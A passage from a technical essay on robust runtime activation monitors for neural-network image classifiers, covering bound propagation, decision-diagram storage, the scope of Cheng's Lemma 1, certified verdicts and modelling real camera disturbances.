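IBP's lower bound for $m_2$ is just below zero, so the second bit is undecided and the monitor also stores 10, even though no permitted perturbation of $a$ produces that pattern. The IBP box also has four times the area of the zonotope box, which in this case is exactly the reachable set. The input $(0.42, 0.2)$, where $x_1$ has moved by almost twice the radius, has the feature vector $(0.5, -0.06)$ and the pattern 10. Both monitors built with IBP accept this input, and both built with zonotopes raise a warning.

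Better bounds help here only by narrowing the intervals. A zonotope also records which values can occur together, but Cheng's conversion uses only $l_j$ and $u_j$. For example, suppose one neuron's value is $\varepsilon$ and another's is $-\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ between −1 and 1. The two can never both be positive, but each interval contains zero, so both bits are undecided and the monitor still stores 11, the pattern for both being positive.

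### How a decision diagram stores them

Writing out $2^q$ words for each training input would soon become impossible. The binary decision diagram avoids this. Cheng's example is the pattern (1, –, –, 0), which stands for the words 1000, 1010, 1100 and 1110. As a logical formula it is simply

$$b_1 \wedge \neg b_4,$$

so the diagram needs two decision points. The first tests $b_1$ and goes to "no" if it is 0. The second tests $b_4$ and goes to "no" if it is 1 and to "yes" if it is 0. Nothing tests $b_2$ or $b_3$.

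Bryant (1992), in *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, gives three rules for shrinking a diagram. One of them deletes any decision point whose two branches lead to the same place, so the finished diagram has no decision points for a variable that doesn't affect the answer. An undecided bit therefore makes the diagram for a single pattern smaller. For example, a forty-bit pattern with thirty undecided bits stands for more than a billion words, but its diagram has ten decision points.

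Cheng notes that the translation causes no exponential growth. That is right for each pattern taken alone, but the monitor stores the union of many patterns, and there the order in which the diagram tests the variables can matter enormously. One of Bryant's examples is the formula

$$a_1 b_1 \vee a_2 b_2 \vee \dots \vee a_n b_n.$$

Bryant's formula describes a monitor that is a union of $n$ patterns, each with two bits set to 1 and all the others undecided. The diagram has $2n$ decision points if it tests $a_1, b_1, a_2, b_2$ and so on, but $2(2^n - 1)$ if it tests all the $a$'s before the $b$'s. For twenty patterns over forty neurons, that is 40 decision points or about 2.1 million. Twenty patterns without undecided bits never need more than 800 in any order, because at most twenty partial words can still match a pattern at each level. Undecided bits make each pattern easier to store, but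 they can make a union much harder to store. Bryant's formula is an extreme case, and Cheng reports no diagram sizes for his robust monitors.

The known limits come from plain pattern monitors. The practical limit is about 200 variables, though Henzinger and colleagues ran out of memory at 84 neurons. In the 2018 paper, the neurons to monitor on the traffic-sign network were chosen by how strongly the class score reacts to them, measured by its derivative with respect to each neuron's value. In the layer just before the output, this derivative is usually the weight connecting the neuron to the class score. Leaving a neuron out has the same effect as marking its bit undecided in every pattern.

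Despite the memory failure, a decision diagram can sometimes hold 84 neurons. In *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022) stored 84 neurons of a traffic-sign classifier with at least two bits per neuron, so at least 168 variables. They wanted to find parts of a box that no training input comes near, and their patterns had no undecided bits, so a robust monitor on the same layer might need more or less memory.

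A monitor can also store the patterns without the diagram. In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues describe another team's pattern monitor that keeps all the words in an array on a graphics processor and compares a new word with all of them at once. The same idea would work for undecided bits, though the tutorial does not discuss this. Each pattern would need a second row of bits marking which positions count, and a new word would match if it agreed with the pattern at all of those positions. For 60,000 training inputs and forty neurons, the two arrays would take 600 kilobytes. The order of the variables would no longer matter, but each lookup would have to compare the new word with every pattern.

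### More than two ranges per neuron

A single bit says very little about a neuron's value. Cheng therefore generalises the monitor to several bits per neuron and works out the case of two. Three thresholds $c_1 < c_2 < c_3$ divide the values into four ranges:

| Value of the neuron | Code |
|---|---|
| $v > c_3$ | 11 |
| $c_2 \le v \le c_3$ | 10 |
| $c_1 < v < c_2$ | 01 |
| $v \le c_1$ | 00 |

In the robust version, each neuron receives every code from that of its lower bound through that of its upper bound. This rule covers all ten cases that Cheng lists. The monitor then stores every combination of the neurons' codes.

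With thresholds of −0.5, 0 and 0.6 for both neurons of the small network, the IBP bounds around $a$ give {10, 11} for $m_1$ and {01, 10, 11} for $m_2$, so the monitor stores six of the sixteen possible words. The zonotope bounds give {10, 11} and {10}, so it stores two. The plain monitor stores one. A decision diagram represents such sets easily. For {01, 10, 11}, for example, it only has to check that at least one of the two bits is 1.

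Cheng points out that both simpler monitors are special cases. Setting $c_1$ to minus infinity, $c_2$ to the lowest recorded value and $c_3$ to the highest gives the min-max monitor, and every training input then has the code 10 at every neuron. Setting $c_1$ to minus infinity and $c_3$ to plus infinity gives the on-off monitor, since only $c_2$ then matters.

Both recipes need some care that Cheng's footnote on them does not mention. In the robust version, the thresholds for the min-max case must be the stretched limits $L_j$ and $U_j$. If $c_3$ stayed at the highest recorded value, the training input that produced that value would normally have an upper bound above it. The neuron would then get the code set {10, 11}. Code 11 has no upper limit, so the monitor would accept arbitrarily high values for that neuron as long as the other neurons' codes matched.

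The on-off recipe mishandles values exactly at the threshold, because the on-off monitor gives them the bit 0 but the two-bit monitor puts a value equal to $c_2$ in the upper range. After a ReLU, no value is negative and many are exactly zero, so with $c_2 = 0$ every neuron would always have the code 10 and the monitor would never warn. To avoid this, one can use $c_1$ as the on-off threshold and set $c_2$ and $c_3$ higher than any value the neuron can reach.

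Using more bits per neuron also reduces the number of neurons the monitor can cover. With a limit of 200 variables, it can cover 100 neurons at two bits each. Another drawback mentioned in the tutorial is that the number of differing bits (the Hamming distance) loses its physical meaning. For example, 01 and 10 encode neighbouring ranges but differ in both bits, while 00 and 10 differ in only one bit even though another range lies between the two they encode.

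The encoding in the 2022 paper solves this but needs a third bit. Its codes for four ranges are 000, 001, 011 and 111, so each step up changes exactly one bit. This would also help a robust monitor, because any run of neighbouring ranges becomes one pattern with undecided bits. For example, the two middle ranges, 001 and 011, become 0–1, where the dash marks the undecided bit. Some of these patterns also cover combinations such as 010, but no value ever has those codes.

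### Several boxes per class

Henzinger and colleagues draw a box around each cluster of a class's feature vectors. Their clustering method, k-means, requires the number of clusters in advance, so they keep adding clusters until another one improves the fit by no more than a set fraction. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* leaves open which clustering method suits monitors best.

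Cheng formulates his algorithm for one box but expects it to combine easily with such extensions. The natural way to do this is to cluster the recorded feature vectors as before, then build each cluster's box from its members' bounds. The 2022 paper's definition of a monitor with several boxes requires every training input's feature vector to lie in at least one box. The robust version requires the whole set of bounds around each training input to lie in a single box.

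Suppose the small network has a second training input of the same class, $(0.4, 0.4)$. The zonotope bounds around it are $[0.6, 1.1]$ for $m_1$ and $[-0.3, 0.2]$ for $m_2$. A single box for both inputs is $[0.3, 1.1]$ by $[-0.3, 0.5]$, with an area of 0.64. It accepts the point $(0.4, -0.2)$, which neither input can reach. Two separate boxes exclude that point and cover an area of 0.40. With IBP, the single box has an area of 1.00 and the two separate boxes cover 0.84. Clustering removes 38% of the accepted area with zonotope bounds but only 16% with IBP, because the looser IBP boxes overlap more.

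The monitor of Henzinger and colleagues keeps separate boxes for each class and, in operation, checks only those of the class that the network predicts. If a small perturbation changes the prediction, the monitor checks the boxes of the wrong class and may warn even though the feature vector lies in a box of the right one. To prevent this, one can continue the bound propagation to the output to find every class that the network might predict for the perturbed input, and add the training input's bounds to a box of each. Accepting a vector that lies in any class's box would also work, but the monitor would no longer detect when the features of one class come with the predicted label of another. Henzinger and colleagues leave out training inputs that the network misclassifies, so a robust version of their monitor would offer no protection around those inputs.

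### What it costs to build and run

For each training input, a plain monitor needs one ordinary pass through the network up to layer $k$. A robust monitor needs an ordinary pass up to layer $k_p$, then one bound computation from there to layer $k$. With IBP, the total computation is at most about double that of a plain monitor, based on an estimate by Gowal and colleagues. Merging adds two comparisons per neuron for a box. For a decision diagram, the computation needed for merging depends on the diagram's current size.

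Computing tighter bounds for a large data set can take days, but the merging rule allows a shortcut that Cheng's paper does not use. One first computes the IBP bounds for a training input. If they lie inside the box built so far, tighter bounds would too and could not change the box, so one can skip computing them. For a pattern monitor, only the bits that IBP leaves undecided need tighter bounds. How much work this saves depends on how loose the IBP bounds are for the network.

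The software also has to support every layer between $k_p$ and $k$. LeCates and Wu list convolutions, batch normalisation and ReLU among Luna's operations, but not max pooling, which the 2018 digit classifier uses twice. For that network, one would have to place the perturbation after the second pooling layer or choose another tool. IBP can handle max pooling because the largest value in a patch never falls when its inputs rise. The new interval runs from the largest lower bound in the patch to the largest upper bound.

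Retraining the network usually means rebuilding the monitor. This isn't necessary when only the layers after $k$ are retrained, because the values and bounds at layer $k$ stay the same. Cheng, Wu and colleagues retrained only those later layers in 2022 to make their network less confident in unfamiliar regions.

In operation, the input is the camera image itself, so there are no bounds to compute, and the robust monitor applies the same test as the plain one. Henzinger and colleagues timed both kinds of plain monitor on 10,000 digit images. Their box monitor took 2 seconds to watch four layers, and the pattern monitor took 17 seconds to watch one. The pattern monitor therefore needed less than 2 milliseconds per image, while a camera that delivers ten images a second leaves 100 milliseconds for each.

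## What exactly is guaranteed, and what is not?

The guarantee is Lemma 1 in Cheng's paper, which gives no proof. Suppose a robust monitor with perturbed layer $k_p$ and radius $\Delta$ warns on an input $x$. Then no training input $v$ satisfies

$$|G^{k_p}_i(x) - G^{k_p}_i(v)| \le \Delta \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Equivalently, the monitor accepts every input that lies within $\Delta$ of a training input at layer $k_p$. The distance $d(x,v)$ is the largest difference in any one coordinate between the activations of $x$ and $v$ at that layer (the maximum norm).

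### The proof

Take an input $x$ with $d(x,v) \le \Delta$ for some training input $v$. Its values at layer $k_p$ are among the perturbed values that the bounds around $v$ account for, so

$$l_j \le G^k_j(x) \le u_j \quad \text{for every monitored neuron } j.$$

For the min-max monitor, $L_j \le l_j$ and $u_j \le U_j$, because the loop over the training data never raises $L_j$ or lowers $U_j$. The feature vector of $x$ therefore lies in the box.

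In the pattern monitor, if $l_j > c_j$, the value for $x$ also exceeds $c_j$, so its bit and the stored bit are both 1. If $u_j \le c_j$, both bits are 0. Otherwise the bit is undecided and the monitor stores both values. The word for $x$ is therefore always in the store. The same argument works with several bits per neuron, because the code for $x$ lies between the codes of $l_j$ and $u_j$.

The proof requires sound bounds, a store that never shrinks, and a network that computes the same function in operation as during construction (in exact arithmetic). The bounds don't have to be tight, so a monitor built with IBP has the same guarantee as one built with zonotopes. A monitor that never warns has it too, so the guarantee is useful only if the monitor also has a decent detection rate.

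A warning from a robust monitor proves more than a warning from a plain monitor. When the perturbation is applied to the pixels, the warning proves that every training image differs from the current one by more than $\Delta$ in at least one pixel, though not necessarily the same pixel for each training image. A single dead pixel in the camera can therefore put an otherwise familiar image outside the guaranteed region, although the monitor may well still accept it.

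### How stable an accepted verdict is

A corollary that Cheng's paper does not include follows from the triangle inequality. Suppose $x$ lies within $\Delta - \rho$ of a training input $v$, and a disturbance of size at most $\rho$ at layer $k_p$ turns $x$ into $x'$. Then

$$d(x',v) \le d(x',x) + d(x,v) \le \rho + (\Delta - \rho) = \Delta,$$

so the monitor accepts $x'$ too. In the small network from the earlier sections, with the training input $a = (0.6, 0.2)$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, the input $(0.64, 0.2)$ lies 0.04 from $a$. The monitor will go on accepting it after any change of up to 0.06 in each coordinate. A training input itself has the full margin $\Delta$, and an input at distance exactly $\Delta$ has none.

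Using the corollary in operation requires knowing the distance from each new image to the nearest training input. That means keeping the training data and searching it for every image, which an activation monitor otherwise avoids.

*On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (Hagai and Weiss, 2024) uses the same inequality for a classifier that gives each image the label of the closest training image. If the closest training image of any other class is farther away by more than $\delta$, no change smaller than $\delta/2$ can alter the label. The guarantee covers only half of $\delta$ because a change can move the image away from one class and towards another at the same time. A monitor compares the distance with a fixed radius, so its margin shrinks by at most $\rho$.

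### Verdicts that a tiny change can flip

The corollary covers only neighbourhoods of training inputs. With zonotope bounds and $a$ as the only training input, the min-max monitor for the small network accepts exactly the inputs with $x_1$ between 0.5 and 0.7 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3. It accepts $(0.69, 0.2)$ but warns on $(0.71, 0.2)$, which differs by 0.02 in $x_1$.

Any monitor that accepts some images and warns on others must give different verdicts to some pair of images that differ by one grey level in one pixel. If you turn an accepted image into one that triggers a warning, changing one pixel by one grey level at each step, the verdict must change at some step. A designer can only choose where these pairs lie. Cheng's construction keeps them at least roughly $\Delta$ away from the training inputs.

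The same pairs also show that a tiny change can remove a warning. This is worse for safety than adding one, because an unfamiliar object may trigger a warning in one frame and none in the next, after a slight change in the light. Lemma 1 only guarantees when the monitor will not warn. Guaranteeing that a warning survives small changes requires certified detection of unfamiliar inputs, which usually involves training the network for that purpose.

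### Silence on wrong answers

Lemma 1 covers only the monitor's verdict, so the network's answer can still be wrong when the lemma holds. An attack can cause such errors even in a network that is normally accurate. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It correctly classified all the training images and 93.81% of the test images. When they attacked it with changes of up to 0.031 in each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, its accuracy fell to zero on both sets.

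A robust monitor added to this network, with a single set for all classes and a radius of 0.031 at the pixels, is certain to accept a nearby, misclassified version of every training image. A larger radius would only add to these undetected errors. The best of the networks that Yang and colleagues trained to resist such attacks correctly classified about 50% of the test images and 76% of the training images under attack.

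### Closeness at a hidden layer

When $k_p$ is above 0, the lemma concerns the values at hidden layer $k_p$. Two images that look the same to a person may be more than $\Delta$ apart at that layer, in which case the monitor may warn on one of them. Conversely, the monitor is certain to accept an image of an unfamiliar object if its values at that layer are within $\Delta$ of a training image's, however different the two images look.

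One can convert such a guarantee back into pixels. If $k_p = 1$ and the first layer has weights $W$ followed by ReLU, a change of $\varepsilon$ in every pixel moves neuron $i$ by at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The monitor therefore accepts every image within

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\Delta}{\max_i \sum_j |W_{ij}|}$$

of a training image. In the small network each of these sums is 2, so a radius of 0.1 at the hidden layer guarantees only 0.05 at the input. For a deeper perturbed layer one can multiply the largest sums of all the layers before it, but the resulting $\varepsilon$ is usually tiny.

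### Monitors with a separate set for each class

If a monitor checks only the set for the predicted class, the last step of the proof of Lemma 1 fails. The bounds around $v$ contain the feature vector of $x$, but those bounds may not be in the set the monitor checks.

To repair the proof, let $C(v)$ be all the classes that the network predicts for inputs within $\Delta$ of $v$. The guarantee holds around $v$ if the monitor has stored the bounds around $v$ in the set for each class in $C(v)$. There are two ways to ensure this.

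The simpler one is to show that $C(v)$ contains only one class. Bound propagation through to the output can prove this by showing that the lowest possible score of that class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. For ordinary networks, this works only at very small radii. The attack by Yang and colleagues shows that the proof fails for every CIFAR-10 training image at a radius of 0.031. On handwritten digits at a radius of 0.1, it fails for at least half of the training images with one of their two networks.

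The changes a tool can prove harmless are smaller still. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, used zonotopes to find the largest radius at which they could prove the predicted class stays the same. For ten correctly classified test images, the average radius was 0.0175 with a convolutional digit classifier and 0.0017 with a CIFAR-10 network.

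Training the network to resist attacks makes its predictions more stable, but mainly against the kind of change used in training. Hagai and Weiss tested a public model trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel. They kept the overall size of the change the same, measured as Euclidean distance, but let some pixels change by more than 8/255. Accuracy fell below 5%, and the attack also worked on training images. A robust monitor with a radius of 8/255 would not protect against these changes either, because they fall outside that radius.

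The other way is to store the bounds under every class that the network might predict for a nearby input, as described in the previous section. This always works, even when loose output bounds add classes that no perturbed input can reach. But each extra class's set then includes features typical of another class. If most training inputs have many reachable classes, the sets become nearly identical, and the monitor loses the advantage of separate sets.

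### How many new inputs the guarantee covers

Lemma 1 applies to a new image only if some training image lies within $\Delta$ of it. Yang and colleagues, who were studying how far apart the classes are, published figures that allow an estimate of the distance to the nearest training image. They measured the maximum-norm distance from each test image to the nearest training image with a different label, then repeated the measurement with random labels. With ten classes, random labels rule out only about a tenth of the training images, so the second measurement slightly overestimates the distance to the nearest training image.

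| Data set | Radius usual in robustness research | Smallest distance | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.290 | 0.904 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.098 | 0.475 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.102 | 0.271 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.483 |

In the first three data sets, the measurement found no test image within the usual radius of a training image, though the random labels could have hidden a few. A test image with a single close neighbour has a one in ten chance of sharing its label, so the chance of missing three such images is one in a thousand. In Restricted ImageNet, which has larger photographs in nine classes, the zero distance comes from duplicated images.

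The distances are so large because the maximum norm measures only the largest change in any pixel, and shifting a pen stroke sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel white. Choosing a radius to match these distances would not solve this, because an evenly grey picture lies within 0.5 of every image. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes are only 0.212 apart. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports a smallest distance between classes of 0.07 for German traffic signs.

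Cheng concludes that the robust monitor "only focuses on inputs that are genuinely distant from the training data". At the usual radii, nearly every new image in these data sets is distant in this sense, so the lemma does not apply to it. The monitor accepts such an image only if the box or pattern set happens to contain its features. Any fall in false alarms on these images is an experimental finding that does not follow from the lemma. The lemma may cover more images on a race track, where a camera passes the same scenery repeatedly, but Cheng reports no distances.

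Collecting more data helps slowly. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove that if all $d$ input values lie between 0 and 1,

$$n \ge 37\,\lceil 1/\delta \rceil^d$$

independent training points are enough for a new point to have a training point within $\delta$ with a probability of at least 99%. The constant 37 comes out of a short calculation. Divide the space into $N = \lceil 1/\delta \rceil^d$ cells with sides no longer than $\delta$. A new point can lack a close neighbour only if its cell contains no training point. For a cell with probability $p$, the chance that the new point falls there and all $n$ training points miss it is $p(1-p)^n$, which is at most $1/(en)$. Over all the cells this adds up to at most $N/(en)$, or just under 1% for $n = 37N$.

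For a 28-by-28 image and a radius of 0.1, the formula gives $37 \times 10^{784}$ images. That many is enough but far more than necessary, because $N$ only has to count the cells that real images can fall in. Nobody knows how many such cells there are for camera images.

The prospects are better at a hidden layer. *OCCAM* (2024) measured distances between the features that three image networks extract, and found that the distance to the nearest sampled image falls quickly as the sample grows. This distance was smallest in the maximum norm, as expected, because the maximum norm of a vector never exceeds its Euclidean norm. Whether the distances fall below a useful $\Delta$ depends on the network and the layer. An engineer can check this by recording the values of held-out images at layer $k_p$ and counting how many lie within $\Delta$ of a training image.

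Henzinger and colleagues call a monitor with full coverage converged, meaning that no further input from the known classes would enlarge it. A converged monitor never warns on a correctly classified input from those classes. No finite data set can prove that a monitor has converged, so convergence is an ideal and not something to test for.

For new inputs in general, the realistic alternative is a statistical guarantee. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) consider it infeasible in practice to guarantee that a learned component never fails, because its environment is too uncertain. They propose using the known data points in each box of a monitor to bound the probability of a wrong verdict there, for instance with Hoeffding's inequality. A second bound would limit the error in judging whether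 a future input falls into one of the boxes. They leave combining the two bounds to future work.

The same inequality also gives a simple bound on false alarms. If one runs $m$ independent images from the operating conditions through a finished monitor, then with 99% confidence the true false-alarm rate exceeds the measured one by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 100}{2m}}.$$

With 10,000 images this is 1.5 percentage points, which is more than the 1% that Cheng considers unacceptable for driving. If none of the 10,000 images triggers a warning, a sharper calculation puts the rate below 0.05% with the same confidence. These bounds cover new inputs, which Lemma 1 does not, but they hold only as long as the images seen in operation resemble the test images. They also assume that the images are independent, and successive video frames are far from independent.

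### Certifying single verdicts in operation

Bound propagation can also run while the system is operating, around each incoming input instead of each training input. For an input $x$ and a radius $\rho$, it gives an interval $[l_j, u_j]$ for every monitored neuron. A min-max monitor, plain or robust, then has three possible outcomes:

- **Certified accept:** every interval lies inside the stored one, so no change of size $\rho$ can cause a warning.
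- **Certified warning:** at least one interval lies entirely outside the stored one, so no change of size $\rho$ can remove the warning.
- **Undecided:** neither is the case.

For a pattern monitor, the bounds give a pattern with undecided bits. The verdict is a certified accept if the store contains every word that matches the pattern, and a certified warning if it contains none.

In the small network, the stored intervals around $a$ with zonotope bounds are $[0.3, 0.7]$ for $m_1$ and $[0.1, 0.5]$ for $m_2$. With $\rho = 0.02$, the bounds on $m_1$ stay inside for all four inputs below, so $m_2$ determines the outcome:

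| Input | $m_2$ with zonotopes | Outcome | $m_2$ with IBP | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.65, 0.2) | [0.36, 0.44] | accept | [0.32, 0.48] | accept |
| (0.67, 0.2) | [0.40, 0.48] | accept | [0.36, 0.52] | undecided |
| (0.69, 0.2) | [0.44, 0.52] | undecided | [0.40, 0.56] | undecided |
| (0.75, 0.2) | [0.56, 0.64] | warning | [0.52, 0.68] | warning |

Loose bounds do a different kind of damage here. During construction they enlarge the acceptance region, whereas in operation they leave more verdicts undecided.

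The method works for any input, however far from the training data, and it can certify both warnings and the absence of a warning. But the system needs a rule for inputs that the method can't certify either way. Treating them all as warnings adds false alarms. Using the monitor's ordinary verdict adds none, but that verdict isn't guaranteed to stay the same under a small change.

A third policy is to warn only when the warning is certified. With a plain monitor, this policy gives the same guarantee as Lemma 1. If $x$ lies within $\rho$ of a training input $v$, the bounds around $x$ contain the feature vector of $v$. The plain monitor has stored that vector, so a warning on $x$ can't be certified. An engineer could then change the radius without rebuilding the monitor, but the system must compute bounds for every frame.

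Liu and colleagues apply run-time bounds to the network's answer instead of a monitor's verdict. They reject an input if they cannot prove that its predicted class is stable within a chosen radius. They had noticed that correctly classified inputs tend to have larger proven radii than misclassified ones, whether the errors were natural or caused by an attack. On 100 random images of each kind, their digit classifier gave these rejection rates:

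| Required radius | Correctly classified | Misclassified | Altered by a fast gradient attack (step 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0% | 48% | 59% |
| 0.010 | 4% | 80% | 97% |
| 0.016 | 28% | 100% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the method could hardly separate images altered by this attack from correctly classified ones, because both had an average radius of 0.0017. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network, which had an accuracy of 74%, was too weak.

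The check by Liu and colleagues and an activation monitor address different problems. Liu and colleagues left out inputs that belong to none of the known classes, though a network can assign such an input to a class with great stability. An activation monitor is meant to catch those inputs, but it may accept a familiar-looking image even if a tiny change would alter the predicted class.

Speed was an obstacle in 2020. An exact proof took 11 seconds on average for a network with only 100 neurons. The zonotope method took between 0.07 and 2.7 seconds on a desktop processor, and only one of the 34 networks met the 100-millisecond limit for a camera that takes ten images a second. Liu and colleagues did not use a graphics processor, so these times could be shortened.

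*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents Clemont, a tool that stores inputs and outputs during operation and compares them instead of using bounds. It raises an alarm when a new input lies within a chosen distance of an earlier one but their outputs differ by more than a set amount. Each alarm includes the conflicting earlier inputs so a person can inspect them.

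Clemont doesn't use the network's internals, so the network's size doesn't matter. Gupta and colleagues ran it on models with more than 350 million parameters and on images with about 150,000 values, and each decision took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. They fed the models a mix of ordinary and deliberately altered images. On CIFAR-10, a model trained for robustness had about a fifth as many violations as an ordinary one, but on CIFAR-100 the number was almost the same for both kinds of model, with slightly fewer for the robust one.

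An alarm from Clemont proves that the network treats two similar inputs differently. Gupta and colleagues show that a network that is stable everywhere never triggers an alarm, but that a lack of alarms does not prove stability, since it only means that no such pair has occurred so far. The distances in Yang's data suggest that unrelated photographs would rarely be close enough to compare, so the method is best suited to video and to repeated or manipulated images. One could apply the method to an activation monitor by recording the monitor's verdicts in place of the network's outputs. Clemont would then detect when the monitor accepts one frame and warns on a nearly identical one, but only after both have occurred.

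## Does the guarantee hold for real disturbances and deployed software?

Lemma 1 assumes that a disturbance changes each coordinate of the perturbed layer by at most $\Delta$, and that the network computes with exact real numbers. Neither assumption holds exactly in a car with a camera and a graphics processor.

### What the box leaves out

When the perturbation is at the pixels, the permitted images around a training image form a box in which every pixel may change by up to $\Delta$, independently of the others. This describes faint sensor noise better than dimmer light, which darkens all the pixels together and the bright ones most. If the light falls by 10%, a pixel with value 0.8 drops to 0.72. That change of 0.08 is about ten times a radius of 2/255 (about 0.008), which covers a dimming of only about 1% for this pixel.

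A radius of 0.08 would cover the dimming, but it would also include every combination of independent pixel changes up to that size. In the German traffic-sign data, two images of different classes are only 0.07 apart, so the box around one would contain the other. Smaller boxes can also contain images that a person would label differently. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues searched for misclassified images within 0.03 or 0.05 of handwritten digits and had nine other networks vote on each one. In 6.9% of cases, the networks voted for the supposedly wrong answer, for instance because a 0 now looked like a 6. On CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.95%. When they checked one network per data set by eye, the rates were higher, at about 13% for the digits and 6% for CIFAR-10.

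The box describes camera movement even less well, because shifting the image by one pixel can turn black pixels white. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) notes that norm-bounded changes cannot directly model a new viewpoint.

Some real disturbances should trigger a warning. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists blurred camera images, worn sensor mountings and unexpectedly heavy fog among the causes of distribution shift, which a monitor is supposed to detect. Mild blur and thin mist may be part of normal operation, so choosing the permitted range of disturbance also sets the boundary of the operational design domain (ODD).

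### Bounds over a transformation

One can describe the disturbance by a few physical parameters and compute bounds over those instead of enlarging the box. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) models brightness and contrast by replacing each pixel value $p$ with $\psi p + \varphi$. The tool Semantify-NN builds such parameters into the network so that verifiers written for boxes can handle them.

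The same approach would work for a monitor, though Cheng's paper does not use it. An extra layer before the network would take a brightness factor $s$ as its only input and have the pixels of the training image $v$ as its weights, so that it outputs $s\,v$. In the small network from the earlier sections, if the brightness of $a = (0.6, 0.2)$ varies by 10% either way, a box needs a radius of 0.06 to cover the variation.

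| Assumed disturbance | Method | $m_1$ | $m_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness factor 0.9 to 1.1 | Zonotope (exact) | [0.46, 0.54] | [0.18, 0.42] |
| Brightness factor 0.9 to 1.1 | IBP | [0.34, 0.66] | [0.14, 0.46] |
| Box of radius 0.06 | Zonotope (exact) | [0.38, 0.62] | [0.18, 0.42] |
| Box of radius 0.06 | IBP | [0.26, 0.74] | [0.06, 0.54] |

With zonotopes, the brightness model reduces the accepted area to a third of the box's. IBP loses much of this advantage because it does not track shared inputs. A zonotope also needs one noise term for the brightness, instead of 784 for a small digit image. But the factor $s$ alone produces only a line of images, and a real dimmed image also contains noise. Covering both requires a small independent change to every pixel, which brings back the 784 noise terms.

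In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of model to an airborne wildfire detector made by Elbit Systems. They put a layer with a single input, the strength of the fire signal, before the detector and checked whether its confidence could fall below the starting value as the signal grew. The verifiers settled every query in under five minutes. Blur was much harder. The sensor's manufacturer supplied a function describing how the optics spread a distant fire over a 5-by-5-pixel patch, but verifiers cannot process it directly, so Refaeli and colleagues used a second network to imitate it. A proof that relies on this second network applies to the real sensor only as far as the imitation is accurate.

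Rotation requires another step, because each pixel's value is a curved function of the angle. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) encloses this curve between two straight lines. The method fits the lines to the pixel's values at sampled angles, then moves them outward to cover the angles in between. The size of this correction depends on a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the gap between curve and line can change with the angle. IBP corresponds to using horizontal lines. The paper's tool, Super-DeepG, ran up to 526 times faster than its predecessor and certified networks on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, without special training for rotations. The proofs assume that interpolating between the pixels of a stored image gives what a tilted camera would record.

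Splitting the range of angles into pieces tightens the bounds but requires more computations. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) combines rotations of up to 2 degrees, contrast changes of up to 10% and brightness changes of up to 1%. Splitting each of these three ranges into four to ten pieces requires 64 to 1,000 bound computations per image. A monitor built from 60,000 digit images would need 3.8 million to 60 million.

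### Disturbances without a formula

Some disturbances have no convenient formula. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) shows how to learn them from examples with a conditional variational autoencoder, a generative model that turns an image and a short code into a disturbed version of the image. The perturbation set consists of the outputs for all codes within a chosen range. The paper proposes using such sets to certify robustness to image corruptions and changes in lighting. This approach assumes that the examples cover the disturbances the camera will encounter and that the model can reproduce them. Building a monitor this way would require propagating the bounds through the generative model first, which would loosen them.

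Cheng's option of perturbing a hidden layer assumes that ordinary disturbances change every neuron in that layer by at most $\Delta$, instead of modeling the light or the lens. This assumption has to be tested with measurements, because bound propagation cannot check it.

### Choosing the radius and the layer from recordings

Cheng, who gives no rule for choosing $\Delta$ and $k_p$, does not state the values used on the race track either. Repeated recordings could supply both. For sensor noise, one films a motionless scene under constant light and measures the standard deviation $\sigma$ of each pixel. Two frames then differ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. If the noise is normally distributed, the chance that any of $d$ pixels differs by more than $t\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ is at most

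$$2d\,(1 - \Phi(t)),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Keeping this below 1% requires a radius of about $6.2\,\sigma$ for a 28-by-28 image and $7.6\,\sigma$ for an image with 150,528 values. With noise of one grey level, that means about 6/255 and 8/255.

To account for changes over the day, one can record the same scenes at different hours and measure, for each pair of images, the largest difference in any neuron at layer $k_p$. If the $n$ pairs and a new pair are drawn independently from the operating conditions, the new pair's difference exceeds all $n$ measured differences with probability at most $1/(n+1)$, whatever the distribution. With 999 pairs, this bound is 0.1%. The proof of Lemma 1 also works with a separate radius for each neuron, which helps when some neurons vary far more than others.

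One can choose $k_p$ by repeating the measurement at several layers, computing the bounds with each layer's radius, and keeping the layer that gives the narrowest intervals at the monitored layer. Bounds that start at a later layer pass through fewer layers and so have less chance to loosen, but the network may already have amplified the disturbance by then.

Parameter ranges for transformations also need evidence. Refaeli and colleagues used the manufacturer's blur model, which laboratory measurements had confirmed to within the sensor noise. They set the lowest fire intensity from simulation and the highest from the sensor's limits.

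### When rounding breaks a proof

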